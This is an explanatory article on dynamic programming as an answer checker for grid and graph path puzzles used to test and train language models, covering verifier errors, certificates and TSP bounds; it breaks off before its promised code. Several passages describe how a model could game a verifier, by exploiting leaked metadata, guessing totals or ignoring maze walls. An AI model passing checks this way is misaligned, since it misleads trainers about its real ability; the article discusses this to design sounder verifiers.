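# Dynamic programming as an answer checker for path-optimisation puzzles, and the limits of exact-answer grading

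## What is a path-optimisation task, and what does a verifier do?

A path-optimisation task is a puzzle that asks for the route with the lowest or highest total through a grid or a graph (a set of points with links between them), under stated rules of movement. Programmers have long practised on such puzzles. AI researchers now also give them to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because a short program can work out the right answer and grade the model's reply against it, so nobody has to read the reply. Here is a small example.

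```
2 1 4
3 5 6
3 1 2
```

The route starts in the top left cell and finishes in the bottom right cell. Each move goes one cell to the right or one cell down. A route's total is the sum of all the cells it visits, including the start and finish, and the best route is the one with the lowest total.

The route along the top row and then down the right-hand side, for instance, visits 2, 1, 4, 6 and 2, for a total of 15. It is legal but not the best, since going down, right, down, right totals 2 + 3 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13. Every legal route consists of two moves right and two moves down in some order, so there are only six routes, and a reader can check by hand whether any of them beats 13. The best total that any legal route achieves is the *optimum*, which several routes may share.

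Listing every route quickly becomes impractical as the grid grows. Project Euler's *Path Sum* (2004), an exercise on a website of mathematical programming problems, sets the same task on an 80-by-80 grid, which has more than 10^46 legal routes. The usual alternative is dynamic programming (DP), which solves each smaller part of a problem once, stores the results and combines them. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the task for language models that matches the grid above almost exactly. Its program fills a square grid with random whole numbers from 1 to 9 and asks for the path with the smallest total, moving only right and down. It then extracts the number from the model's reply and compares it with the minimum that DP finds. The easiest grids are 3-by-3.

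A dozen lines of code can solve a path-optimisation task better than a language model can by hand. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the model such a task to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand when a calculator would be quicker and more reliable. The teacher already knows the answer and wants the pupil to learn the method. In *RLVE*, the grading program may run code and the model may not, so a simple program can grade a task that is hard for the model.

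### Grading by program

The *verifier* is the whole grading program. It reads the model's output, compares it with a reference answer or with the rules of the puzzle, and returns a score. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers for faults, lists the inputs as the task, a specification of the right answer, and the model's output. For the grid, these are the nine numbers with their rules, the optimum, and the model's text, which might be only a number, or two pages of working with a number somewhere near the end.

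The *reference solver* is the program that computes the answer the verifier grades against. It helps to distinguish the solver from the rest of the verifier because they can fail separately. For example, the solver may compute the right total for the grid while the rest of the verifier fails to find the model's total in its two-page response.

*Exact-answer grading* gives full credit if the model's final answer equals the reference, and no credit otherwise. A model that answers 15 for the grid has probably found a real route and added it up correctly, but it receives no credit, the same as a model that answers 500.

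A *false negative* is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. For example, a model that finds the optimum but writes it as a word scores zero if the verifier looks only for digits. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. This can happen if the reference solver always steps to the neighbouring cell with the smaller number. From the 2 it goes right to the 1 (smaller than the 3 below), then right again to the 4 (smaller than the 5), and from that corner it can only go down. It returns 15. A verifier that uses this solver accepts 15 from any model that makes the same choices. It also rejects the true optimum, so one bug produces both kinds of error.

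*Before the Model Learns the Bug* defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that it rejects. These rates are easy to misread because equal rates can come from unequal numbers of errors. Suppose a model answers 100 grids, 80 of them correctly, and the verifier rejects 4 of the 80 correct answers and accepts 1 of the 20 wrong ones. Both rates are 5 per cent, although the verifier made four false-negative errors and only one false-positive error.

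Both definitions also depend on what "correct" means, which somebody has to choose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes this point about reasoning. If "correct" means only that the final total is right, as it does in exact-answer grading, then a model that misreads two cells and reaches the optimum by luck has answered correctly. If the steps must also be sound, the same reply is a false positive whenever the verifier accepts it.

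People can grade answers too, but *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, argues for programmatic checks because human preferences are subjective and cost money to collect. Another language model can judge whether a reply meets each item on a list of criteria, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "semi-verifiable". That may be the best option for an essay, but a program can check the total of a route through a grid without a human or model judge.

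### Scoring a model and training it

The same verifier can be used in two ways. The first is to benchmark a model without changing it. The model answers a set of puzzles, and its score is the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

A verifier's second job is to supply the reward in training. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. An established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model to score answers in line with people's preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else.

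The training program gives the model the grid puzzle and samples several attempts, or *rollouts*, say eight. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. One adds up the top-row route and stops at 15, another takes an illegal diagonal step, and perhaps two reach the optimum. The verifier gives those two a 1 and the other six a 0. An update step then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the text of the two successful rollouts slightly more likely and the text of the others slightly less likely. The program then repeats the process with another grid.

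The model gets no worked solutions in this loop. It develops its methods because replies that used them tended to pass, so a verifier's errors are more serious in training than in testing. On a benchmark, a false negative makes the score slightly too low, and somebody can correct it later. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) says that in training, a false negative penalises the model for behaviour that deserved a reward, and a false positive rewards it for a wrong answer.

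The two jobs often share code. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on the language model of the same name, describes a software library that uses the same functions to sample and score rollouts for both. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard from 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks. They found the same double use, though one startup employee estimated that requests for training were perhaps ten to twenty times as common as requests for benchmarking.

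### Making new puzzles

A puzzle stops being a reliable test of a language model once its answer is public. Project Euler sets one fixed 80-by-80 grid, and a personal archive of solutions prints the answer on a page also titled *Path Sum*. Language models learn from web text, so a model could produce that number without adding up a single route. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that widely used benchmarks had leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and warned that conclusions from those benchmarks might be unreliable. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length.

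The general technique is *procedural generation*, in which a program both makes and grades the puzzles. Zeng and colleagues define a "verifiable environment" as a triple, E = (I, P, R), where I is an input template, P is a problem generator and R is a verifier. For the running grid, the template contains the rules in words, with a gap for the numbers. The generator draws nine numbers to fill the gap, and the verifier computes the optimum for those numbers and grades the reply. Each draw *p* gives a concrete question, I_p, and its verifier, R_p. The generator also takes a difficulty level *d*, a whole number from 0 upwards. For a grid, the obvious choice is to let *d* set the side length. During training, their system raises *d* in each environment once the model does well at the current level.

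Two public collections built on this design include path puzzles:

- Reasoning Gym, which Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, introduced, is a library of over 100 generators with verifiers, on subjects from algebra to games. Its shortest-path task uses a grid of five to eight rows and columns in which each cell has, by default, a 40 per cent chance of being a wall. The cells carry no costs, so the fewest steps win. The model may move in all four directions, and it must list its moves or write "infeasible" if no route exists.
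- RLVE-Gym, from Zeng and colleagues, is a suite of 400 environments. Many come from programming competitions, and others from logic puzzles and classical algorithms. The list includes environments named ShortestPath, LongestPath, Maze and GridBFS.

Fresh puzzles make memorised answers nearly useless. A 3-by-3 grid with a number from 1 to 9 in each cell can be filled in 9^9 ways, about 387 million, and a 4-by-4 grid in nearly two quadrillion. A model that had memorised even a million answers would rarely be given one of those puzzles. Random draws can still repeat on a 3-by-3 grid, so Stojanovski and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that no two generated instances are identical.

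A model can still pass without doing the intended work if the generator leaves a pattern it can exploit. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment that generates faulty set-ups for training AI models and asks for the fault. An early version leaked the answers through metadata in the prompt, so a simple keyword rule got full marks until the developers closed the leak. A grid generator would have a similar flaw if it always put the smallest numbers down the left side and along the bottom. The model could pass by adding up those numbers every time, without comparing routes.

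Generating puzzles also removes the need for people to label answers, since the solver computes the reference answer for each grid. Collecting problems instead can be expensive. Zeng and colleagues cite roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of processor time for DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

Someone still has to write the template, the generator and the verifier, and a mistake there affects every puzzle the environment makes, whereas a wrong label in a hand-made test spoils one question. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their environments by hand. They had tried using leading language models, but found it hard to keep the wording unambiguous, the generator reliable and the verifier able to handle the variety of replies models give. By contrast, He and colleagues had a language model write the code for their environments, including the grid puzzle. They then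 removed bad environments using a model as judge and a test of whether harder settings really were harder, which left 418 of roughly 800.

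## How does dynamic programming find the right answer, and where does its guarantee end?

The running grid is small enough to list every legal route.

| Moves | Numbers visited | Total |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, down, down | 2, 1, 4, 6, 2 | 15 |
| right, down, right, down | 2, 1, 5, 6, 2 | 16 |
| right, down, down, right | 2, 1, 5, 1, 2 | 11 |
| down, right, right, down | 2, 3, 5, 6, 2 | 18 |
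| down, right, down, right | 2, 3, 5, 1, 2 | 13 |
| down, down, right, right | 2, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 11 |

The minimum total is 11, and two routes achieve it. The faulty solver that always steps to the neighbour with the smaller value returns 15 because, once it has stepped to the 4, it can no longer reach the 1 in the bottom row.

Four of the six routes pass through the 5 in the centre. Two of them reach it with a total of 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, and the other two with 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. All four have the same choices from there, so a route with 10 will end with a total 2 higher than the route with 8 that makes the same remaining moves. A program can therefore drop the routes that reach the centre with 10 without working out how they end, and dynamic programming makes the same kind of comparison at every cell.

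### Bellman's principle and the recurrence

Richard Bellman developed the method for problems in which each of a series of decisions changes the state of a system. The state describes the system at a given moment, and for the grid it is the current cell. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) called a sequence of decisions a policy. His "principle of optimality" is that in an optimal policy, whatever the first decisions are, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that those decisions led to. Otherwise, replacing the remaining decisions with better ones would improve the whole policy.

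Bellman thought that listing every policy was impractical because it demands too much information. Somebody partway through a process needs to know the best next decision from the current state, and does not need a complete plan for every possible sequence. He wrote this as an equation:

f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p))

Here f_N(p) is the best return from state p with N decisions left, and T_k(p) is the state that decision k leads to. For the grid, the program takes a minimum instead of a maximum and adds the number in each cell along the way.

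Bellman's equation looks forward from a state to the end. The usual grid program works from the start instead, using the mirror image of his principle: if an optimal route passes through a cell, then its first part is a best route to that cell. Let C(i,j) be the lowest total of any legal route from the start to the cell in row i and column j. Then

C(i,j) = cost(i,j) + min(C(i−1,j), C(i,j−1))

In words, the best total for a cell is its own number plus the smaller of the totals stored above it and to its left. Cells in the top row have only a left neighbour, cells in the left column have only the one above, and the start stores its own number. For the running grid, the program fills in this table:

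```
2   3   7
5   8  13
8   9  11
```

The centre's own number is 5, and the totals above it and to its left are 3 and 5, so its total is 5 + 3 = 8. The finish's own number is 2, and the totals above it and to its left are 13 and 9, so its total is 2 + 9 = 11. The online tutorial *Dynamic Programming* points out that the program may go row by row, column by column or along diagonals. It only has to fill in the cells above and to the left of each cell before the cell itself.

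Induction proves that C(i,j) always equals the lowest total of any legal route to the cell. This is true at the start, where the only route is the starting cell itself. For any other cell, suppose it is true of the neighbours above and to the left. Every route to the cell makes its last move from one of these neighbours. The part before that move is a legal route to the neighbour, so its total is at least the neighbour's stored value. The whole route's total is therefore at least the smaller stored value plus the cell's own number. The best route to the neighbour with the smaller value, followed by one more move, has exactly this total, so C(i,j) is correct for this cell too. The same argument applies to each cell in turn, up to the finish.

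### Recovering and counting the best routes

To recover a route as well as the value 11, the program stores a predecessor for each cell, the neighbour that supplied the smaller value, and then walks back from the finish. In the running grid, the finish's predecessor is the cell to its left, which stores 9. That cell has an 8 above it and an 8 to its left, so the program must break a tie. Picking the cell above gives the route "right, down, down, right", and picking the cell to the left gives "down, down, right, right". Changing a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" in the code might switch the program from one route to the other.

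Bellman noticed that, in general, several policies can be optimal but they all have the same value, and that knowing all the values is enough to work out every optimal policy.

A second recurrence counts the optimal routes to each cell, N(i,j). At the start, N is 1. For every other cell, N equals the N of the neighbour with the smaller stored value, or the sum of both neighbours' N if their stored values tie.

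```
1   1   1
1   1   1
1   2   2
```

The only tie is at the middle of the bottom row, where 1 + 1 = 2, and the 2 carries over to the finish. A puzzle's author can use this count to check whether the best route is unique, which matters if the verifier compares routes instead of totals.

Some solvers cannot provide a route. Each row of the table depends only on the row above it, so a programmer can save memory by keeping one row at a time. The final total is still right, but the program no longer has the information it needs to retrace the route.

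### How much work the method saves

Project Euler's 80-by-80 grid has more than 10^46 routes, but dynamic programming fills a table of just 6,400 cells, with at most one comparison and one addition per cell.

The saving is easier to express for a layered graph, in which links run only from one layer of points to the next. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to find the paths with the lowest total weight in such graphs and used a DP solver to grade them. With L layers of K points each, listing every path takes about K^L steps. DP takes about L × K^2, because in each layer it compares K ways into each of K points. The paper's graphs have up to seven layers and up to six points in a layer. At that size, the formulas give 279,936 steps for listing every path and 252 for DP,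 though the true counts are lower because the first and last layers hold only one point. With 20 layers of ten points, the formulas give 10^20 steps for listing and 2,000 for DP.

The most efficient method for a program may not be the easiest for a language model to learn. Alberghi and colleagues trained some models on worked examples that followed DP layer by layer, and others on examples that followed one path to its end, backtracked and tried another. The backtracking examples were about 75 per cent longer, so with the same total amount of training text, the models trained on them saw about a third fewer graphs. They still found the best path more often on new graphs. A model that finds the best path may therefore have used a quite different method from the reference solver's.

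### The table as a proof

The induction shows that the recurrence is right, but a programmer can still make a mistake in the code. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes such a case in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. Mathematicians had proved the algorithm correct, and the library's developers had tried their version on a few networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that had failed the program's test, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The developers needed some days to find the bug. The commercial program Mathematica had a similar error in version 4.2, which returned 2 as the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, although no such x exists.

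After the LEDA bug, two of the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, adopted the rule that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check. A *certifying algorithm* does this by returning a *certificate*, or witness, along with its output. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, then tests whether the certificate proves the output correct for that input.

A DP table can serve as a certificate, which a checker tests by looking for legal moves that would lower a stored value. For each move, the checker adds the table's value for the starting cell to the grid's number in the destination cell. If the sum is smaller than the table's value for the destination cell for any move, the table fails.

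The running grid has twelve legal moves. For nine of them the sum equals the stored value exactly. The other three have something to spare:

- From the left of the middle row into the centre, 5 + 5 = 10 against a stored 8, which leaves 2 to spare.
- From the centre to the right of the middle row, 8 + 6 = 14 against a stored 13, which leaves 1.
- From the right of the middle row down to the finish, 13 + 2 = 15 against a stored 11, which leaves 4.

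Along any route, the running total and the stored value both start at 2. Each move adds the new cell's number to the running total, and adds that number minus the move's spare amount to the stored value. The stored value at the finish is 11, so the route's total is 11 plus the sum of its spare amounts. For example, the route down, right, right, down uses all three of the moves above, and its total is 11 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 18. No spare amount is negative, so no route can total less than 11. A route with a total of 11 exists, so 11 is the optimum, and the optimal routes are exactly those whose moves all have a spare amount of zero.

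This argument holds wherever the table came from, so a verifier could take a table and a route from an untrusted solver, check the twelve moves, add up the route and compare the two totals. If the greedy solver supplied its route of 15 and a table that ended in 15, the table would fail on at least one move, because a route of 11 exists. A table whose values are too low can pass, but it proves less. A table with 2 in every cell passes all twelve checks but proves only that no route totals less than 2. A correct checker that requires both a bound and a legal route that meets it will therefore never accept a wrong optimum.

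Mathematicians call this pairing *linear programming duality*. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Each one has a partner, called its dual, and any solution to the dual bounds every solution to the original. In the dual of a shortest-path problem, each point is given a value. The value may not rise along any link by more than the link's length, and the aim is to make the finish's value exceed the start's by as much as possible. The largest possible difference equals the length of the shortest path. McConnell and colleagues stress that users need to understand only the easy half of the theory, why a matching pair proves optimality, and not why a matching pair always exists.

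If a verifier wants to trust the stored number without seeing a route, it needs a stricter test. McConnell and colleagues list three conditions for a graph with positive costs:

- The start has value 0.
- No link can lower a value.
- Every other point has some incoming link that accounts for its value exactly.

This test can accept wrong distances when some links are free. Suppose the start has a single link, which costs 1 and leads to point u, and free links join u and v in both directions. The true distance to both is 1, but a table that stores 0 everywhere still meets all three conditions, because u's value accounts for v's and v's accounts for u's. Numbering the points and requiring the numbers to rise along any free link that accounts for a value prevents this, because two points can no longer account for each other's values. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah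 built a checker that uses each point's depth in the tree of shortest paths as its number. She proved with Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that the checker accepts exactly the outputs it should. The checker and its proof together take about 450 lines. The grid in the running example cannot have this problem, because no route through it can return to a cell.

Checking can also be much quicker than solving. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for graphs that may have negative weights, takes on the order of n × m steps for n points and m links (*Verifying Shortest Paths in Linear Time*, 2024). Checking a finished table takes one comparison per link. With 1,000 points and 10,000 links, solving takes about ten million steps and checking takes ten thousand. On a right-and-down grid, checking is no quicker because filling in the table also uses each move once,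 so the only reason to check is to catch bugs.

### Where the recurrence fails

The induction relied on two facts about the puzzle. The values above and to the left were final before the program used them, and any legal route to a neighbour could continue into the cell, adding the same amount to its total however it had reached that neighbour. A small change to the rules can make either fact false.

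Allowing moves in all four directions removes the guarantee that the values are final. Each cell's value then depends on its neighbours' values, which depend on it in turn, and a single sweep through the grid may miss the best route. Suppose that a puzzle's author changes the rules to allow all four directions but leaves the old solver in place, and that the generator produces this grid:

```
1  9  1  1  1
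1  9  1  9  1
1  1  1  9  1
```

The old solver returns 15, the best total for a route that moves only right and down. A route that goes down the left side, up the middle column and down the right side avoids every 9 and totals 11. A checker would catch the mistake because the old table stores 5 at the bottom of the middle column and 12 in the cell above it. Moving up adds only 1 to the total, so the 12 should be at most 6.

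One repair is to keep lowering values until no move can lower any of them, which is how Bellman-Ford works. Another is to settle the point closest to the start, then the next closest, and so on, which Quanta Magazine describes in an article on shortest paths. Sometimes no repair is needed. Four-way movement adds twelve moves to the running grid, but none of them can lower a value in its table, so 11 is still the optimum.

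Negative numbers are harmless if the route can move only right and down, because the induction works for numbers of either sign. If the route can revisit cells, there may be no lowest total. For example, if a cell holds −3 and its neighbour holds 1, every round trip between them lowers the total by 2. The closest-first method can fail even without such a cycle, because a negative number further on may give a lower total for a point that the program has already settled.

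Forbidding the route to visit any cell twice would prevent the endless round trips, so a best route would exist again. But whether a move is legal would then depend on which cells the route has already visited, so the current cell would no longer be enough to describe the state.

A simpler rule of this kind shows what goes wrong. Suppose the route through the running grid still moves only right and down, but may not move in the same direction twice in a row. Only two of the six routes are allowed. Right, down, right, down has a total of 16, and down, right, down, right has a total of 13, which is the optimum.

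Now suppose the programmer patches the solver to store the direction of the last move with each cell's best total and to block any move that repeats it. At the centre, the solver compares a total of 8, for a route that arrived by moving down, with 10, for a route that arrived by moving right, and keeps the 8. That route must next go right, to the 6, and then down to the finish, for a total of 16. The solver returns 16 because, at the centre, it discarded the route with a total of 10, which would have finished at 13.

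The repair is to make the last direction part of the state, so that each cell stores two values:

right(i,j) = cost(i,j) + down(i,j−1)

down(i,j) = cost(i,j) + right(i−1,j)

Here right(i,j) is the smallest total for a route that reaches cell (i,j) by moving right, and down(i,j) is the smallest total for one that reaches it by moving down. Both values are 2 at the start, and a value is infinite if no legal route can achieve it. The centre now keeps both the 10 and the 8. From the 10, a route can move down to the middle of the bottom row for 11 and then right to the finish for 13. From the 8, it reaches the finish at 16. The solver returns the smaller total, 13, and the induction works again because the two values record everything the rule depends on.

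A fuel limit needs the same treatment. *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026) describes a system that plans driving routes from requests in ordinary language. In its example, a driver with 10 per cent of battery left wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a restaurant. The state has to include the place, the remaining charge and the number of stops already made. The system may drop a partial route only if another one at the same place is at least as good on distance, charge and stops, and strictly better on at least one. If it compared distance alone, it might drop a route that had detoured to a charging station, even if that was the only route able to finish.

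In *CRAFT*, a language model writes a new version of this comparison rule for each request. Elmahallawy and Eldawy acknowledge that a rule that ignores one of these quantities can discard the best route, so their evaluation did not rely on the planner's own guarantee. They replayed each route with a hand-written checker and compared the correct routes with optima they had computed by brute force.

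### When the state becomes too large

A larger state means more work. Recording the last direction doubles the number of values to store, and recording up to 20 units of fuel multiplies it by 21. To enforce the rule against visiting a cell twice, the state must include the set of cells visited so far, and an 8-by-8 grid has 2^64 such sets, or about 18 billion billion.

The travelling salesman problem is the best-known case. It asks for the cheapest round trip that visits every city once. Quanta Magazine gives the number of possible trips through 15 cities as more than 87 billion. Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, found a way to apply DP to it. To finish a trip as cheaply as possible, one needs to know the current city and which cities remain, but not the order of the earlier visits. Let D(S,j) be the lowest cost of starting at city 1, visiting every city in the set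 S and ending at city j, which belongs to S. Then

D(S,j) = min over i of [ D(S without j, i) + c(i,j) ]

where i is the city visited just before j, and c(i,j) is the cost of travelling between them. If S contains only j, then D(S,j) is the cost of going there directly from city 1. After filling in the values for the full set, the program adds the cost of returning to city 1 from each possible last city and takes the smallest result.

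MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* gives the number of states as on the order of n × 2^n for n cities. The program examines up to n previous cities for each state, so the work grows as n^2 × 2^n. For 15 cities that is about 7 million steps, far fewer than 87 billion. For 20 cities it is about 4 × 10^8, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in less than half a second. For 50 cities it is about 3 × 10^18, and the same computer would need about 90 years and have to store more than 10^16 values.

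Held and Karp wrote in *A dynamic programming approach to sequencing problems* (1961) that solving large problems directly by DP was impractical. A University of Waterloo bibliography lists a 1962 report whose author used DP to solve problems with up to ten cities on an IBM 1620.

Each additional city roughly doubles the work, so faster computers help less than one might expect. Stoian (2024), in *TSP Escapes the Curse*, found the first faster version of the algorithm in sixty years, but the work still roughly doubles with each added city. *Solve weighted TSP in O((2-ε)^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, was still marked as unsolved in August 2026. It asks for an algorithm that replaces the 2 with a smaller number.

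### Checking a route without solving the puzzle

A verifier does not always need a solver. Zeng and colleagues left slow solvers out of RLVE-Gym wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding one. To make a Sudoku puzzle, their generator fills in a complete grid and then hides some cells. The verifier checks the model's reply against the Sudoku rules, so it accepts any valid solution, including one that differs from the generator's original grid. Another of the paper's examples is the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a path through a graph that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed path is far easier than finding one, because a program can do it in one pass.

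This works because any legal answer to these puzzles is correct. In a path-optimisation task, the answer must also be the best legal one. Given a round trip through 50 cities, a program can quickly confirm that the trip visits each city once and costs 103 in total, which shows that the optimum is at most 103. To show that 103 is the optimum, the program must also establish that no other trip costs less. McConnell and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in logic. One set of values that makes a formula true proves that the formula can be true. A proof that no such set exists may be exponentially long, although each of its steps is easy to check.

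Building the puzzle around a known route therefore does not guarantee that the route is optimal. Suppose a generator had chosen the route along the top row and down the right side of the running grid, filled in the other cells at random and recorded 15 as the answer. The chosen route proves that the puzzle has a legal solution and that the optimum is no higher than 15. But the random numbers created three better routes, with totals of 11, 11 and 13. A verifier that accepts only 15 would reject a model that found any of these and accept one that only matched the generator's total.

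The generator can ensure that no route has a lower total than its chosen one, for instance by putting a 1 in each of that route's cells and larger numbers everywhere else, but a model could then simply follow the 1s. A better way is to build the proof of optimality along with the route. In a graph with weighted links, the generator can give each point a value and set each link's weight to the rise in value along it plus a spare amount, which is zero on the chosen route and zero or more elsewhere. The same sum as in the running grid then shows that no other route can have a lower total. This takes no search, though the generator still has to choose values that keep the weights sensible and do not reveal the route.

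### Proving a bound when the table is too large

For problems such as the travelling salesman, the usual way to prove that a solution is optimal is *branch-and-cut*. A fast method finds a good round trip, and a separate calculation then tries to prove that no trip is shorter. The technique goes back to *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 1954).

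The calculation gives each link a variable, which is 1 if the trip uses the link and 0 if not. Each city must have two links in use, and any group that doesn't include every city must have at least two used links leading out of it, which prevents the trip from splitting into separate loops. The program then relaxes the problem by allowing fractions between 0 and 1. Every real trip still satisfies the relaxed rules, so the lowest relaxed total cannot be higher than the best trip's total. There are far too many groups of cities to write down a rule for each, so the program adds a rule, called a "cut", only when its current solution breaks it. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson were surprised to find that they needed very few of the possible rules.

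If the relaxed total is below the cost of the best known trip, the program branches. McConnell and colleagues give an example with six cities. The best known trip costs 10, but the relaxed total is 9, so a trip costing 9 might exist. The relaxed solution counts one of the links as half used. The program therefore splits the trips into those that include this link and those that do not, and calculates a new bound for each group. Both bounds are 10. Every trip belongs to one of the two groups, so none costs less than 10, and the known trip is optimal.

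Real problems may need many thousands of branches, and nobody can promise how long the program will take, but in practice it often does far better than DP. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Exact TSP algorithm* point out that methods without a guaranteed time limit can be faster than methods with one. According to Quanta Magazine, the solved maps grew from 49 cities in the 1950s to 2,392 in the 1980s and 85,900 in 2006. McConnell and colleagues report that a heuristic (a method that aims for good answers without guaranteeing the best) found the trip for the largest of these maps, and that the bounds then proved it optimal.

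The proof also has to allow for rounding errors, because linear programming solvers usually work with rounded decimals and may report a bound that is slightly too high. McConnell and colleagues describe a way to adjust the approximate dual solution until it satisfies every constraint. This can weaken the bound a little but ensures that it is valid.

An optimal solution can be found years before anyone proves that it is optimal. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved that solutions to three open problems from MIPLIB, a public library of hard optimisation problems, were optimal. The proofs took between 11 and 34 minutes. One of the solutions dated from 2019, so a verifier that used it as the reference would have been correct for seven years before anyone could prove it.

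If the program stops before completing its proof, it gives only a range for the optimal cost. Suppose the best known trip costs 103 and the proven lower bound is 100. A model that reports 98 is certainly wrong, and a model that provides a legal trip costing 103 is within 3 per cent of the optimum. The verifier cannot determine whether 103 is optimal, so the puzzle cannot yet be graded on an exact answer. The puzzle's author can leave it out or make it smaller.

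### Using a heuristic as the reference

The substitute that needs the least computation is to run a heuristic and treat its answer as the reference. For a large puzzle, the heuristic's total may well be optimal, but its output doesn't show whether it is. The cheaper-neighbour rule is also a heuristic, and if its total of 15 is the reference, a model that finds a route of 11 gets no credit. This error affects only models that beat the heuristic, so a benchmark with a weak reference can rank a better model below a worse one.

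The author might change the verifier to accept any total of 15 or less. If it checks only the number, a model can write 4 and pass, although no route through the grid has a total that low. The verifier therefore has to require the route and add it up. Even then, it gives full credit to a route totalling 13 as well as one totalling 11, although 13 is wrong when the task is to find the lowest total.

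If the direct route between two cities is never longer than a route through a third, some heuristics guarantee a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. If such a heuristic finds a trip of length 150, the shortest trip has a length of at least 100, so the verifier can reject a claim of 90. A legal trip with a length between 100 and 150 might still be the shortest. A verifier can compare a model's route with the heuristic's, and a trainer can base a reward on that comparison, but matching the heuristic does not prove that the route is optimal.

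## Should the checker compare the number, the path or both?

The running grid has one optimum, 11, but two routes achieve it: right, down, down, right and down, down, right, right. A verifier could grade a model's reply to this puzzle in any of these ways:

- **Value match.** The model reports a total, and the verifier accepts 11.
- **Stored-path comparison.** The model reports a route, and the verifier accepts it only if it is the same route that the reference solver saved.
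- **Path check.** The model reports a route. The verifier follows it through the grid, adds up the numbers and accepts any legal route that totals 11.

### Comparing the route with a stored one

Suppose a puzzle has two optimal paths, and the reference solver saved "right, down, down, right". If a model answers with the other path, "down, down, right, right", a checker that compares paths will give it zero even though the answer is correct. If models find the two paths equally often, this checker will reject half of the correct answers.

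Comparing answers with a single stored path rejects more correct answers as the cells become more alike. In a 10-by-10 grid where every cell holds the same number, every legal route is optimal. Each route has 18 moves, 9 of them to the right, so there are 18!/(9! × 9!) = 48,620 optimal routes, and the comparison accepts only one. Mazes in which only the number of steps matters are often close to this case, because every open cell counts the same.

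*GridRoute* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan routes around square obstacles. Several of its prompts include the same worked example, from (3,7) to (4,3). Some give a seven-step route through (5,3) just before the finish, and another gives a seven-step route through (4,4) instead. These are the two shortest routes on that map. A checker that stored only one of them would wrongly reject the other. The benchmark's scores avoid this problem because they compare lengths.

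### Comparing only the number

Ties do not affect a value match, since all optimal routes share the same total. It also needs only one number from the model. He and colleagues grade their grid puzzle this way. However, a correct total does not show that the model found a legal route. On the running grid, a model might step diagonally from the 1 in the top row to the 6, then down to the finish. That route visits 2, 1, 6 and 2, for a total of 11. The diagonal step is illegal, but a value match cannot detect it because it checks only the total.

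A model can also get the right total by guessing. The six legal routes have five different totals (11, 13, 15, 16 and 18), so a model that names one of these at random is right one time in five. A model that picks a legal route at random and adds it up correctly is right one time in three, because two of the six routes are optimal. If it tries two different routes at random and reports the lower total, it is right 60 per cent of the time, without checking the other four.

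A path check would also accept an optimal route that the model picked by luck, so a 3-by-3 grid would still be an easy test. The two methods differ more clearly on larger grids. A 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 routes of 19 cells each. If each cell holds a whole number from 1 to 9, every total lies between 19 and 171, which allows at most 153 totals. A model that can estimate the typical optimum for such grids can narrow the range much further. Guessing the number is therefore far easier than guessing an optimal route when only a few of the 48,620 are optimal.

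Reasoning Gym's maze task has this weakness. Its prompt contains a maze drawn in arbitrary characters, such as "s" for an open cell and "3" for a wall, and the model must answer with only the minimum number of steps from the start to the goal.

Five sample mazes from the task have answers of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10. In three of them, the answer is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the start and the goal, because the walls do not force a detour. A model that ignored the walls would get those three right. In the other two, the walls add two steps. Any detour adds an even number of steps, so adding two is the natural next guess. Five mazes are too few to estimate how often these shortcuts work, but they show how a model could score well without tracing a route.

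Stojanovski and colleagues list large solution spaces among the library's design principles, partly because they make reward hacking harder. A maze has many possible routes, but its step count has only a few plausible values. Asking for the moves would fit the principle better, and the library's shortest-path task already does this.

The library can support such a check. Stojanovski and colleagues explain that some of its tasks have one correct answer and others have many, and its scoring functions receive the whole puzzle record along with the model's reply. In sample records for Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way of a red one, the reference answer field contains only "None", so the verifier has to check the moves themselves.

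### Checking the route

For a grid with moves only right and down, a path check takes about a dozen lines:

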